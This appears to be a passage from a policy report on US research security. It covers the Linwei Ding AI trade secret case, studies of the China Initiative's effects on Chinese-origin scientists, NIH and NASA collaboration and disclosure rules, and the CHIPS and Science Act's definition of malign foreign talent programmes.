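Prosecutors could still bring the same charges, and Olsen let pending cases continue, so Tao went on trial a month later. The bigger change was in how the department would choose academic cases. Olsen said his division would supervise these cases closely and consider the evidence of intent and materiality and the link to national or economic security. Where those were weak, a civil or administrative penalty might be enough. If the department had applied that standard from the start, it might well not have charged Hu or Chen. Dechert argued that the programme continued in substance, which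 is fair for espionage and hacking but understates the change for universities.

### Theft at Google: the Linwei Ding case

The most prominent AI prosecution, that of Linwei Ding, began two years after the initiative ended. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

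While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. He also founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents described plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. Ding also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Both sets of charges concern the same files, but economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such evidence and upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for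 stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the additional fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

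The theft counts did not depend on Ding's Chinese ties. Prosecutors had to show that Google had valuable information, had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and had not agreed to let him take it. He would have committed the same crime by taking the files to a start-up in Texas. In the Tao case, by contrast, nobody had lost any secrets, and the outcome depended on whether an answer on a form mattered to a funder.

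Trade secret law also covers companies that have never applied for a federal grant. If an engineer copied a company's unpublished code for a model that trains its own successors, prosecutors could charge the engineer with trade secret theft. But the law protects the owner's control over the information, so it doesn't stop the company itself from building such a model, publishing the method or sharing it with a partner in Beijing.

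### Effects on scientists

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues studied the initiative's effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023) by asking scientists how they felt and tracking where they went. They surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending.

About 72% of respondents said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

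These numbers probably overstate the fear somewhat, because worried people had more reason to answer. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show how feelings had changed since 2018. The answers about grants still matter for research security, because a professor who gives up federal money no longer has to follow the funder's disclosure rules. Fear of the rules can therefore reduce the number of researchers they cover.

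To measure migration, Xie and colleagues searched a large publication database for scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and later listed an address abroad on their papers. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose by roughly 75% after the initiative began. About two thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China, up from about half in 2010.

The timing is consistent with the initiative driving people out, but also with other explanations. The number of Chinese scientists in America had been growing, which would raise departures even if each person were no more likely to leave. Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of the data. Most of the leading AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed, but they had secure positions, and people earlier in their careers may have behaved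 differently.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, deals with some of these problems through a comparison group. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much an outcome changed for ethnically Chinese researchers and subtracts the change for others over the same period:

effect = (change among ethnically Chinese researchers) − (change among other researchers)

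Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of academic jobs, cancels out. Using CVs and publication records, the economists found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, such as Britain or Canada.

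Flynn and colleagues also found that anti-Chinese sentiment in the United States led ethnically Chinese scientists there to publish 2 to 6% fewer papers. They found no similar loss among scientists in China, although these scientists began citing American work much less.

The comparison group can't isolate the effect of the China Initiative. The decline in students starts in 2016, two years before the programme, and the same period includes a trade war, tighter visas for Chinese students in some technical fields, and NIH's own inquiries into researchers' foreign ties. Flynn and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of worsening relations. The initiative probably contributed, but nobody has established how much. Neither study reports separate results for AI.

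Even so, losing doctoral students could matter a great deal for AI research, because people who have moved between the two countries write many of the joint papers.

### The case for the programme

Defenders of the initiative first point to the threat from China, which its critics largely acknowledge. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC and opposes reviving the programme, told a House committee in June 2026 that the challenge was real and included economic espionage and theft of intellectual property (Yang, 2026). The initiative also produced serious espionage cases. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium had extradited, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

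The initiative's defenders justify applying it to universities mainly as deterrence. Funders depend on applicants to report their own foreign ties and can rarely check contracts signed in China. If the worst likely penalty is a lost grant, a researcher may decide that a second salary is worth the risk. The National Association of Scholars used this reasoning in *Cracking Down on Illegal Ties to China* to oppose a proposed amnesty for academics who disclosed past foreign ties. It argued that an amnesty would embolden researchers to establish such ties because they would expect no criminal penalty.

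The argument is reasonable, and Lieber's case shows that some researchers do lie when officials ask them directly. But it is hard to tell whether the prosecutions reduced such lies, because nobody knows how many researchers were hiding ties in 2018, and universities were tightening their own checks at the same time. The fear that Xie and colleagues found suggests that the prosecutions changed behaviour. It may have led some people to fill in their forms more carefully, but it also seems to have put people off lawful work, since nearly half of the grant holders wanted to avoid federal funding.

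Deterrence works best when people can tell what is forbidden. Chen faced prison over affiliations that the Energy Department hadn't asked him to list, so even a careful colleague could not have learned from the case what to avoid. Andrew Lelling, one of the five US attorneys who launched the programme, brought the charges against both Lieber and Chen. By December 2021, after leaving office, he was arguing that the initiative had drifted and that the Justice Department should close parts of it to avoid needlessly chilling collaboration. Clear disclosure rules with predictable penalties would probably have deterred more concealment and done less harm.

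### Attempts to revive it

Republicans in Congress have tried to revive the programme through separate bills and instructions attached to the Justice Department's budget. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, as part of a package of 25 bills on China, according to AIP. The Senate did not pass the bill.

Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 1468, in February 2025. It would create the programme within the National Security Division and require it to develop a strategy against "nontraditional collectors" in universities, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 1468*. This wording is almost the same as that of the 2018 fact sheet. By June 2026 the bill had cleared committee and was on the House calendar awaiting a vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 1468* (2026). It will lapse when this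 Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

The attempt to restore the programme through the budget came closer to succeeding. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a 2026 spending bill with accompanying instructions to bring it back. According to a letter of protest from Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, the instructions would have had the National Security Division re-establish an office to counter Chinese spying on American companies and universities, and Chinese attempts to influence them. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, defended the measure as a stand against China's "theft of American technology and innovation", according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*.

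Lawmakers removed the instruction before final passage in January 2026, after 82 groups had backed a letter against it (Advancing Justice | AAJC, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned for the removal, confirmed that the final text did not direct the department to restart the programme (*Community Victory*, 2026).

The next opportunity is the 2027 spending bill for the Justice Department. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 32 to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill was still unfinished on 8 December, when the committee proposed temporary funding for most of the government and full-year bills only for Congress, military construction and veterans (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026).

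As of early December 2026, Congress had not revived the China Initiative. The Justice Department could do so without Congress, because an attorney general created the programme without legislation and another could restore it the same way. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and materiality in court, and the appeals court's ruling for Tao has made that harder where a researcher misleads only a university. They would have a stronger case if the researcher had signed a false answer to a clear question from the funder.

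## Disclosure rules at funders, and when a foreign co-author counts as a foreign tie

Far more academics have lost their posts after inquiries from NIH than after prosecutions under the China Initiative. Journalists had counted 23 research integrity cases in that programme by late 2021. By June 2026, NIH had taken 273 cases to universities and other institutions, and in 122 of them the scientist had resigned or lost their job. NIH funds biomedical research, so the AI work it supports is mostly medical. But it was the first funder to investigate foreign ties on a large scale, and its rules show how a co-authored paper can count as a foreign tie.

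### How a letter became an investigation

On 20 August 2018 NIH's director, Francis Collins, sent American universities an open letter about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. Later that year, according to Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023), NIH began emailing roughly 100 institutions about particular researchers.

NIH awards grants to institutions, not individual researchers, so institutions are primarily responsible for compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Interference in NIH Research*. NIH therefore sent its inquiries to universities. When NIH staff received a tip, or noticed that a paper named a Chinese employer or grant missing from the researcher's NIH paperwork, they wrote to the university, listed the suspected ties and asked it to investigate. The university questioned the researcher, collected documents and reported back, and NIH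 either accepted the answer or asked for more. NIH's *Foreign Interference Summary* calls these "compliance reviews" and says they are not government investigations.

In December 2018 the University of Maryland told Wuyuan Lu, a tenured protein chemist, that NIH had raised concerns about his undisclosed support and affiliations. Some of the allegations seemed to come from his papers, in which he had thanked Chinese co-authors and named the agencies that funded their work. Lu replied that the acknowledgments were courtesies and that his NIH grant had paid for nothing in China. He accepted that he could have disclosed more, but said he had no clear guidelines on what to disclose or where. Fifteen months later NIH asked for more documents, including a contract with Fudan University. Lu said there was no contract because his post there was honorary. He resigned in August 2020 and became a professor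 at Fudan.

The University of Connecticut at first rejected NIH's claims about Li Wang, a physiologist. It found that she had no formal affiliation with Wenzhou Medical University and that the Chinese grant in question belonged to a different Li Wang. Michael Lauer, who oversaw NIH's grants, replied that at least four publications listed her at Wenzhou. The university then searched her emails and laptop, changed its mind and decided to dismiss her. In November 2021 an independent arbitrator ruled that the university had acted without just cause and ordered it to pay her $1.4 million.

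Universities had a lot of money at stake. The University of North Carolina gave the biochemist Yue Xiong 48 hours to resign or be fired. His department chair, Brian Strahl, recalled hearing repeatedly that the university's whole NIH portfolio, close to $1 billion, was at risk unless Xiong left. Some institutions went further than NIH asked. NIH was satisfied when the University of California, San Diego, banned the neuroscientist Xiang-Dong Fu from seeking its grants for four years, but the university kept investigating him and later sought to dismiss him.

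By 12 June 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions about 273 of them, according to *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026). Besides the 122 who left their jobs, institutions excluded another 57 from NIH grants. Most of the job losses came early, with 54 by June 2020, according to Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*, and 103 by March 2023. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases (89%), and about three quarters of the scientists identified as Asian.

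NIH found at least one serious violation in 86% of the cases and none in fewer than 4%. Its definition of a serious violation covers undisclosed grants, talent awards, equity, patents and other financial conflicts, so the 86% is good evidence that many scientists had failed to report things but weak evidence about whether they took anything or harmed anyone. The job losses are even weaker evidence, because universities that feared for their funding had a reason to be harsh, though Lauer argued that outcomes this severe meant the scientists had done something very serious. Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH's director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

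The NSF, which matters much more to AI researchers, found far fewer cases. In 2020 its research security chief said it had discovered 16 to 20 disclosure violations since 2018, all but two related to China (SCMP's *Vast majority of US research institute disclosure violations related to China*).

### What happened to researchers with Chinese collaborators

Most American scientists who work with colleagues in China were never the subject of an NIH letter. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the NIH's inquiries affected them anyway.

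They used publication records to define two groups of life scientists at American institutions. The first had 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second had 78,086 who had written with colleagues in other foreign countries during those years, but with nobody in China up to 2018. The researchers then compared how each group's output changed between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021, using difference-in-differences as Flynn and colleagues did:

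log(1 + output) = β × (ties to China × after 2018) + scientist effect + year effect + controls

β is the change specific to scientists with Chinese ties, after the model controls for fixed differences between people and anything that affected everyone in a given year.

Their papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, fell by 2.1% relative to the comparison group, and citations to those papers fell by 10.1%. Across all their publications, the number of papers barely changed, but citations fell by 10.5%. They didn't make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working more with scientists in other countries. The effect was no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that scientists were reacting more to the general climate than to events on their own campus.

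Jia and colleagues say they can't tell whether citations fell because the work became less valuable or because other scientists became less willing to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China had begun citing American work much less. American scientists with Chinese collaborators probably depend more on Chinese readers, so their citations could fall even if their work was as good as before.

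The researchers also can't fully separate the effect of NIH's inquiries from that of the China Initiative, which began in the same year, or of the pandemic. The decline appears in papers from 2019, before the pandemic, but those papers collected many of their citations during it. Comparing fields gives better evidence for NIH's role. In fields where the share of papers with NIH funding was 14 percentage points higher, the citation loss was about 2.7 points larger. In fields where the share of US–China papers was 4 points higher, the loss was about 6 points larger. AI papers have many Chinese co-authors but little NIH funding, so these results don't clearly predict the effect on AI.

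Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others said they could still work with China, but any mistake in reporting it might bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. These accounts suggest that disclosure rules can discourage collaboration even when they only require scientists to report it.

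### Memorandum 33 and the common forms

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 in January 2021. It directed agencies to protect government-funded research from foreign interference and listed what applicants for funding should disclose. In the same month Congress enacted a defence act that required agencies to make applicants disclose all their current and pending research support. The White House science office had to keep the requirements consistent across agencies.

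The office's 2022 guidance set a broad scope, according to the Congressional Research Service. Applicants should report every resource that supports their research or that they expect to receive, whether domestic or foreign, in money or in kind. In November 2023 the NSF released two common forms for this purpose:

- The Biographical Sketch covers a researcher's qualifications, appointments and positions.
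- The Current and Pending (Other) Support form covers grants and other resources, including those the researcher has applied for.

In February 2024 the White House told every agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research to use the common forms. Adoption was slow. NIH had required key researchers to certify their other support since 2021 (HHS, 2025), but it moved to the common forms only for applications due from 25 January 2026 (NIH, 2026). For applications due from 25 May 2026, researchers must also certify that they completed research security training in the past 12 months.

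The forms apply to senior/key personnel, the researchers a grant proposal names as responsible for the work. Agencies differ in how often these researchers must update their answers after winning a grant.

### A professor with a post in Shanghai

A hypothetical machine-learning professor in Ohio is applying for a federal grant. She has a visiting post at a university in Shanghai, where she spends a month each summer. That university gives her computing time and pays two doctoral students to work on her research. She has also applied to a Chinese agency for a grant.

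| Her connection | Must she list it? |
|---|---|
| The visiting post, paid or unpaid | Yes, in the Biographical Sketch |
| The computing time and the two students | Yes, as in-kind support |
| The Chinese grant application | Yes, as pending support |
| A post in Beijing that ended 15 years ago | Not necessarily, since NIH doesn't require all past affiliations |
| A Chinese language model she downloaded from a public website | Almost certainly not, since it is open to anyone |

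She must also certify that she doesn't belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program, as the CHIPS and Science Act requires.

She could list the Shanghai post and still get the grant. Valdez (2026) told a House committee in *Protecting American Innovation* that active membership of a malign talent programme is the only tie that automatically disqualifies an NIH applicant. For other ties, NIH uses a published decision matrix to decide whether to require, recommend or suggest safeguards, or do nothing. At the NSF, the outcome could depend on which Shanghai university the post is at, because in July 2026 the agency announced a ban on work with listed institutions.

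Suppose she leaves the post out. She has to certify the forms herself. Bell points out in *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* that a university administrator may help prepare them but can't sign for her. By signing, she acknowledges that an omission may lead to prosecution or civil liability under several named laws. The university submits the application, wins the grant and begins to bill the government for her work.

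One of the named laws is the False Claims Act, which makes people liable if they knowingly submit a false claim for government money or make a false statement to get a claim paid. It is a civil law, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government needn't prove that she meant to cheat anyone. The bill can be large:

liability = (3 × the government's loss) + (penalty × number of false claims)

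Each invoice can count as a separate claim. If a court treated the whole of a $500,000 grant as the loss, triple damages alone would be $1.5 million. The defendant's lawyers would reply that the government lost nothing because it received the research it paid for, an argument that helped both Hu and Tao against criminal fraud charges.

Bell argues that the forms have moved liability from universities to individual researchers. The 2021 defence act protects a university from enforcement over a researcher's omission if the university told the researcher about the duty to disclose, didn't know about the omission, and isn't under the researcher's control, but it gives the researcher no such protection. But so far, the government has mostly used the False Claims Act for health-care fraud and against research institutions. All three settlements from NIH's cases were with institutions, two with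 the Van Andel Research Institute and one with the Cleveland Clinic.

The government usually recovers money without a lawsuit. It recovered or agreed on repayment of $39.6 million in 55 of NIH's cases, and Valdez and colleagues count only six cases in which the Justice Department produced the final result. Agencies can also remove a researcher from a grant or end the grant. When choosing a penalty, they consider the harm done, the researcher's intent, whether there is a pattern of omissions, and the training and guidance the researcher had received.

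The common forms make some old defences harder to use. Tao won his appeal because no funder was considering a decision that his university form could have influenced. The professor's forms go to the funder before it makes the award, so she couldn't use that argument. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and materiality, so an honest mistake about an honorary title might not be a crime. Bell therefore goes too far in concluding that such changes eliminate the defences that worked for Hu and Tao.

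### When a co-author becomes a "foreign component"

Researchers report their posts and resources on the disclosure forms. NIH has a separate rule about the project itself, which led to a dispute about co-authorship in 2026. Since at least 2003, grantees have needed NIH's approval to add a foreign component, meaning a significant scientific part of the project that takes place outside the United States. The work counts as a foreign component whether the grantee or a researcher employed abroad does it, and whether or not grant money leaves the country.

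Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (May 2026) reported that parts of NIH were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even when the work was done entirely in the United States. Some grantees said NIH had asked them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their annual progress reports. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an email from one NIH institute required research centres to promise that their authors would not work again with the foreign co-authors NIH had flagged.

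NIH responded on 27 May with notice NOT-OD-26-084, NIH's *Reminder* (2026). The notice says NIH has "not expanded the definition of foreign components", and it repeats the familiar definition. The activities it says "may be significant" include collaborations with researchers at a foreign site that are likely to lead to co-authorship. A few lines later it goes further: "Most instances of co-authorship represent a foreign component."

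Under the first statement, a joint paper is a reason to check whether someone did a significant part of the project abroad. Under the second, NIH presumes that someone did, and the grantee has to show that the paper is an exception. The notice's two examples of exceptions are a foreign co-author who supplied a single reagent, and a foreign researcher who worked with the same American collaborator as the grantee, without either of them knowing about the other until someone drafted the paper. Even then, grantees must report the foreign co-author to NIH as soon as they find out.

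NIH published a further explanation in June, with a table of examples. It lists co-authorship among things that "may be" foreign components, along with foreign laboratory facilities and data collection abroad. Among things that "may not be", it lists a co-author who gave minor editorial feedback and a collaborator who moved overseas after finishing the work. This wording is milder than "most instances" and fits the definition better. But grantees must also get approval before adding a foreign component after an award, so if most foreign co-authors are foreign components, most of them need prior approval. That is close to what Science said grantees had heard in private.

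The health department, NIH's parent, called this "a clarification of longstanding policy, not a new directive" (Fisch 2026, *USA restricts international collaboration*). The definition's wording is longstanding, but universities noticed a change in how NIH applied it. Kristin West of COGR, an association that represents research universities on regulation, told Science that NIH was treating co-authorship as evidence of a foreign component "without looking further". Washington University warned its researchers that NIH was flagging progress reports that listed papers with authors outside the United States. The University of North Carolina told its staff that NIH "now" considers most international co-authors to be a foreign component. It also reminded them that foreign components need prior approval and asked them to list all collaborations, domestic and foreign, as in-kind support (Eisenbarth,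 *Guidance on Foreign Components and Publications*).

Suppose the professor in Ohio has an NIH grant to train a model that finds tumours in scans, and a colleague in Shanghai suggests a better way to train it. If he designs and runs the experiments there, he is doing a significant part of the project abroad, and under any reading of the rule she should ask NIH for approval first. If he only comments on a draft, the June table suggests she needn't ask, though she should still report him if he becomes an author. The rule gives her little guidance on the many ordinary collaborations between these two cases, such as a few long calls about why training keeps failing, and a cautious university will tell her to ask. The rule would apply in the same way if the colleague were in Toronto.

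NIH's instructions on affiliations may also change what the publication data show. If a postdoctoral researcher does the work in Ohio and then takes a job in Shanghai, NIH reasonably wants the paper to give the Ohio laboratory as the affiliation, with the new address in a note. Many papers now in the US–China count may list a Chinese address only because an author moved. If authors follow the instruction, the count will fall even though nobody has stopped working together.

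### The Wolf Amendment and NASA's warnings

NASA has worked under a stricter rule since 2011. The Wolf Amendment, a condition that Congress attaches to the agency's funding, bars it from paying for bilateral collaboration with China's government or any Chinese-owned entity, even if all the NASA money stays in the United States. If the professor used a NASA grant to study satellite images with her Shanghai university, the work would violate the rule even if she disclosed it on the form.

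The word "bilateral" limits the amendment's scope. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, explains that it doesn't cover multilateral projects, in which China is one of several foreign partners. It has also not previously applied to Chinese nationals who weren't representing their government.

Science reported in May 2026 that NASA had told some grantees that their papers with co-authors in China may have broken the rule. According to West, NASA warned some that they could face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. In theory the legal steps are the same as for a false disclosure form, because the grantee accepts money on the condition that it won't support work with China, then bills NASA for such work. A paper that acknowledges NASA funding and lists an author in China can serve as evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since other money may have paid for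 the joint part and researchers often name every grant they hold.

NASA told Rock-Torcivia that it had not adopted a new interpretation of the amendment or issued new guidance, and that it had applied the restriction consistently since 2011. It also said that in autumn 2025 it had set up a "rigorous research security program" with active monitoring and close coordination with law enforcement. NASA's account and the grantees' are compatible, because the agency could have started searching for papers it used to ignore without changing the rule.

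Universities have responded by applying broader restrictions. Northwestern University advises researchers with NASA funding that nobody with connections to a Chinese institution may take part in the funded work, whatever their nationality. This is safer for the university, but it could exclude people whom the amendment has not usually covered, such as a visiting student who is still enrolled at a Chinese university.

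On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would bar researchers from using federal grants for any collaboration with certain countries, including multilateral projects. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported in August that the rule would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to all federal agencies. By then its start date had moved back from October to December.

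### What disclosure can tell a funder

Disclosure works best for people who are willing to be honest. It lets a funder see when a professor has two employers, and check that they aren't both paying her for the same work or together claiming more time than she has. It also gives universities a reason to ask about such ties early. Valdez told the House committee that institutions' own reports rose from just over 10% of NIH's cases in the early years to more than half.

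Disclosure rules work much less well for people who lie. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that NIH relies heavily on self-reports from researchers and institutions. Beyond its required checks before an award, NIH generally doesn't compare these reports with other sources unless it receives an allegation. GAO's *Research Security* identifies this as a weakness because foreign interference often involves conflicts that people don't disclose.

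Published papers are one of the few independent checks on what researchers disclose. Of the 273 cases that NIH took to institutions, 135 began when its own staff found discrepancies between grant documents and publications. NIH's approach to co-authorship in 2026 is therefore somewhat self-defeating. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reports that observers told *Science* the approach gives researchers an incentive to leave foreign co-authors off forthcoming papers. If they do, NIH will have less evidence of foreign ties, and author lists will be less accurate about who did the work.

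The rules also cover very different amounts of AI research. Federal agencies other than the Pentagon and the NSF, including NIH and NASA, supplied about $0.54 billion for academic computer science in fiscal year 2024, or roughly 14% of what universities spent in the field. That figure is only a rough guide to AI, and it leaves out medical AI that NIH funds in other departments. NIH's foreign component rule and the Wolf Amendment therefore probably affect only a modest share of academic AI research. The common forms cover much more, because the NSF uses them too. The NSF may soon require more than disclosure. In December 2026, research groups were still urging it to refine its proposed restrictions on international partnerships (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

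These forms don't cover whether the research itself is dangerous. Suppose the professor and her Shanghai colleagues are training a model on programming puzzles that the model generates. She will disclose the visiting post, the students and the computing time, and the funder will look for overlap and conflicts of interest. The funder can read about the method in her grant proposal, but the disclosure rules don't require it to decide whether anyone should build such a system.

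## The research security provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act

Researchers list their foreign ties on the disclosure forms, and the funder usually decides which ones it can accept. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on 9 August 2022, is best known for subsidising chip factories, but it also contains research security rules for every federal agency that funds research. Under the strictest rule, agencies have no such discretion and may not fund a proposal if one of its senior/key personnel belongs to a malign foreign talent recruitment program.

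### What makes a talent programme malign

The name suggests a state scheme such as China's Thousand Talents Plan. But the legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, covers any "program, position, or activity", so a contract between one professor and one university can qualify. The definition has two parts, and an arrangement has to meet both:

malign programme = (a benefit in exchange for a problematic feature) + (a sponsor of concern)

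Benefits include cash, research funding, free foreign travel, promises of future pay and even honorific titles. They can come from a foreign government or from any organisation based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. In exchange, the researcher does or accepts at least one of nine things:

- passing on, without authorisation, non-public information or materials that an American organisation owns or that a federal award helped develop
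- having to recruit other researchers or trainees
- setting up a laboratory or company, or taking a job, with a foreign organisation in breach of a federal award's terms
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
- being less able to carry out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially duplicates it
- having to win grants from the sponsoring government, with the foreign organisation as the recipient
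- having to leave an American employer or funder out of a paper's acknowledgments, against its rules
- having to hide the arrangement from the employer or funder
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches a federal award's terms.

The second part of the definition concerns the sponsor. It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, any organisation based in one of them, and any other country that the secretary of state adds. It also covers the academic institutions on the Pentagon's 1286 list and the talent programmes on a companion list.

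Chinese arrangements almost always meet the second part of the definition, because every university and company in China is based in a country of concern. Whether an arrangement counts as malign therefore depends on the nine features. A Chinese programme can be malign without being on the Pentagon's list of talent programmes, which weakens the common criticism that the Pentagon's lists leave too much out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the list of talent programmes has only five entries, and that a 2024 staff report for the House's select committee on China called it "wildly underinclusive".

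Two of the nine features in the definition of a malign programme depend directly on the terms of federal awards, so agencies can widen the definition without new legislation. If NSF carries out its planned ban on work with listed institutions, a paid post at one could breach the terms of a researcher's award and therefore also meet the definition.

The statute joins the two parts of its definition with "and", which a reader could take to mean that there are two separate kinds of malign programme. On that reading, a British fellowship with a harsh exit clause would count. North Dakota State University's checklist, *What is a Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP)?* (2024), instead requires a benefit, a problematic feature and a sponsor of concern.

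Congress has considered rewriting the definition. The *United States Research Protection Act* (2025), which the House passed on 24 March 2025, would drop the separate sponsor test, insert "of concern" after each mention of a foreign country, and cover benefits that a government provides indirectly. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the *United States Research Protection Act of 2025*, that July. Neither version appears to have become law.

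### Two researchers take the test

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work at the same American university. Each wants an NSF grant to study how language models can write their own training problems.

Ruth has a three-year contract with a university in Hangzhou, which pays her $60,000 a year to work there each summer. The contract requires her to recruit one young researcher a year and lets her leave early only in extraordinary circumstances. Those two terms are among the nine features, and the payment comes from a Chinese institution, so she can't be one of the senior/key personnel on an NSF proposal. She would still be ineligible if she disclosed the contract and published everything she does in Hangzhou.

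She could become eligible by ending the contract. The ban covers current participation. For past participation, White House guidance allows agencies to "apply mitigation and management measures," according to the Congressional Research Service.

Daniel writes papers with two colleagues in Beijing. They talk every week, share their experiment code and publish the results. Nobody in China pays him, gives him a title or has a contract with him. A malign foreign talent recruitment programme has to involve a benefit, so he can truthfully certify that he isn't in one. He could do so even if his colleagues learned far more from him than anyone in Hangzhou learns from Ruth.

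If the Beijing university paid for Daniel's flight to give a talk, he would receive a benefit without accepting any of the nine features in return. If it paid for the flight on condition that he bring unreleased code from his NSF project, which he had no permission to share, he would meet the definition. If he handed over the same code without getting anything in return, he wouldn't meet the definition, though he might break other rules.

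The case of the professor in Ohio with the visiting post in Shanghai is harder. Her computing time and two students count as benefits, so she needs to check what the post requires in return. She could fail the Act's test if it requires work that substantially duplicates her federal project.

Daniel may still run into trouble at the Pentagon because of his co-authors. The University of Montana's *Introduction to Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs and Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* explains that the Pentagon requires steps to reduce risk if an applicant's co-authors take part in malign programmes. A co-author's contract in Beijing can therefore put conditions on Daniel's grant, though this isn't a ban.

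### What researchers and universities must do

The U.S. Code prohibits an award to any proposal whose senior/key personnel include a participant in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, so one researcher's contract can disqualify a whole team's application. Senior/key personnel must each certify, when they apply and every year during the award, that they aren't in such a programme. The university certifies that it has told them about the rule and that they have complied. A false certification can bring the same legal liability as a false disclosure form.

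Graduate students usually don't have to certify, because agencies don't normally treat them as senior/key personnel. The requirement therefore leaves out people who may be especially vulnerable to pressure, such as students whose scholarships a foreign government can withhold.

The Act is more lenient towards ordinary foreign talent programmes, which offer benefits without the problematic features of malign ones. Grant applicants must disclose them but can still receive funding, while employees of the funding agencies may not join them. Universities can be stricter than the law. The University of California, San Francisco, requires its researchers to get approval before applying to an ordinary programme, according to its *NSF Prohibition on Malign Foreign Talent Program Participation*.

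NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), updated on 24 November 2025, sets out how the agency applies the Act to its grantees. UCSF also states when yearly certification began.

| Rule | Date at NSF |
|---|---|
| No participants in malign programmes among senior/key personnel | Awards made after 20 May 2024 |
| Yearly certification by principal investigators (project leaders) and co-principal investigators | From 7 June 2025, for awards made on or after 20 May 2024 |
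| Research security training within 12 months before a proposal | From 2 December 2025 |
| Foreign contracts and appointment documents kept for NSF to inspect | From 2 December 2025 |
| Certification that the university has no contract with a Confucius Institute, unless NSF grants a waiver | From 2 December 2025 |
| University reports of $50,000 or more from a source linked to a country of concern | Yearly; reports for July 2024 to June 2025 were due by 31 October 2025 |

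The training covers cybersecurity, international collaboration, foreign interference, disclosure, conflicts of interest and the proper use of funds. Researchers can take one condensed course that NSF, NIH, the Pentagon and the energy and agriculture departments accept.

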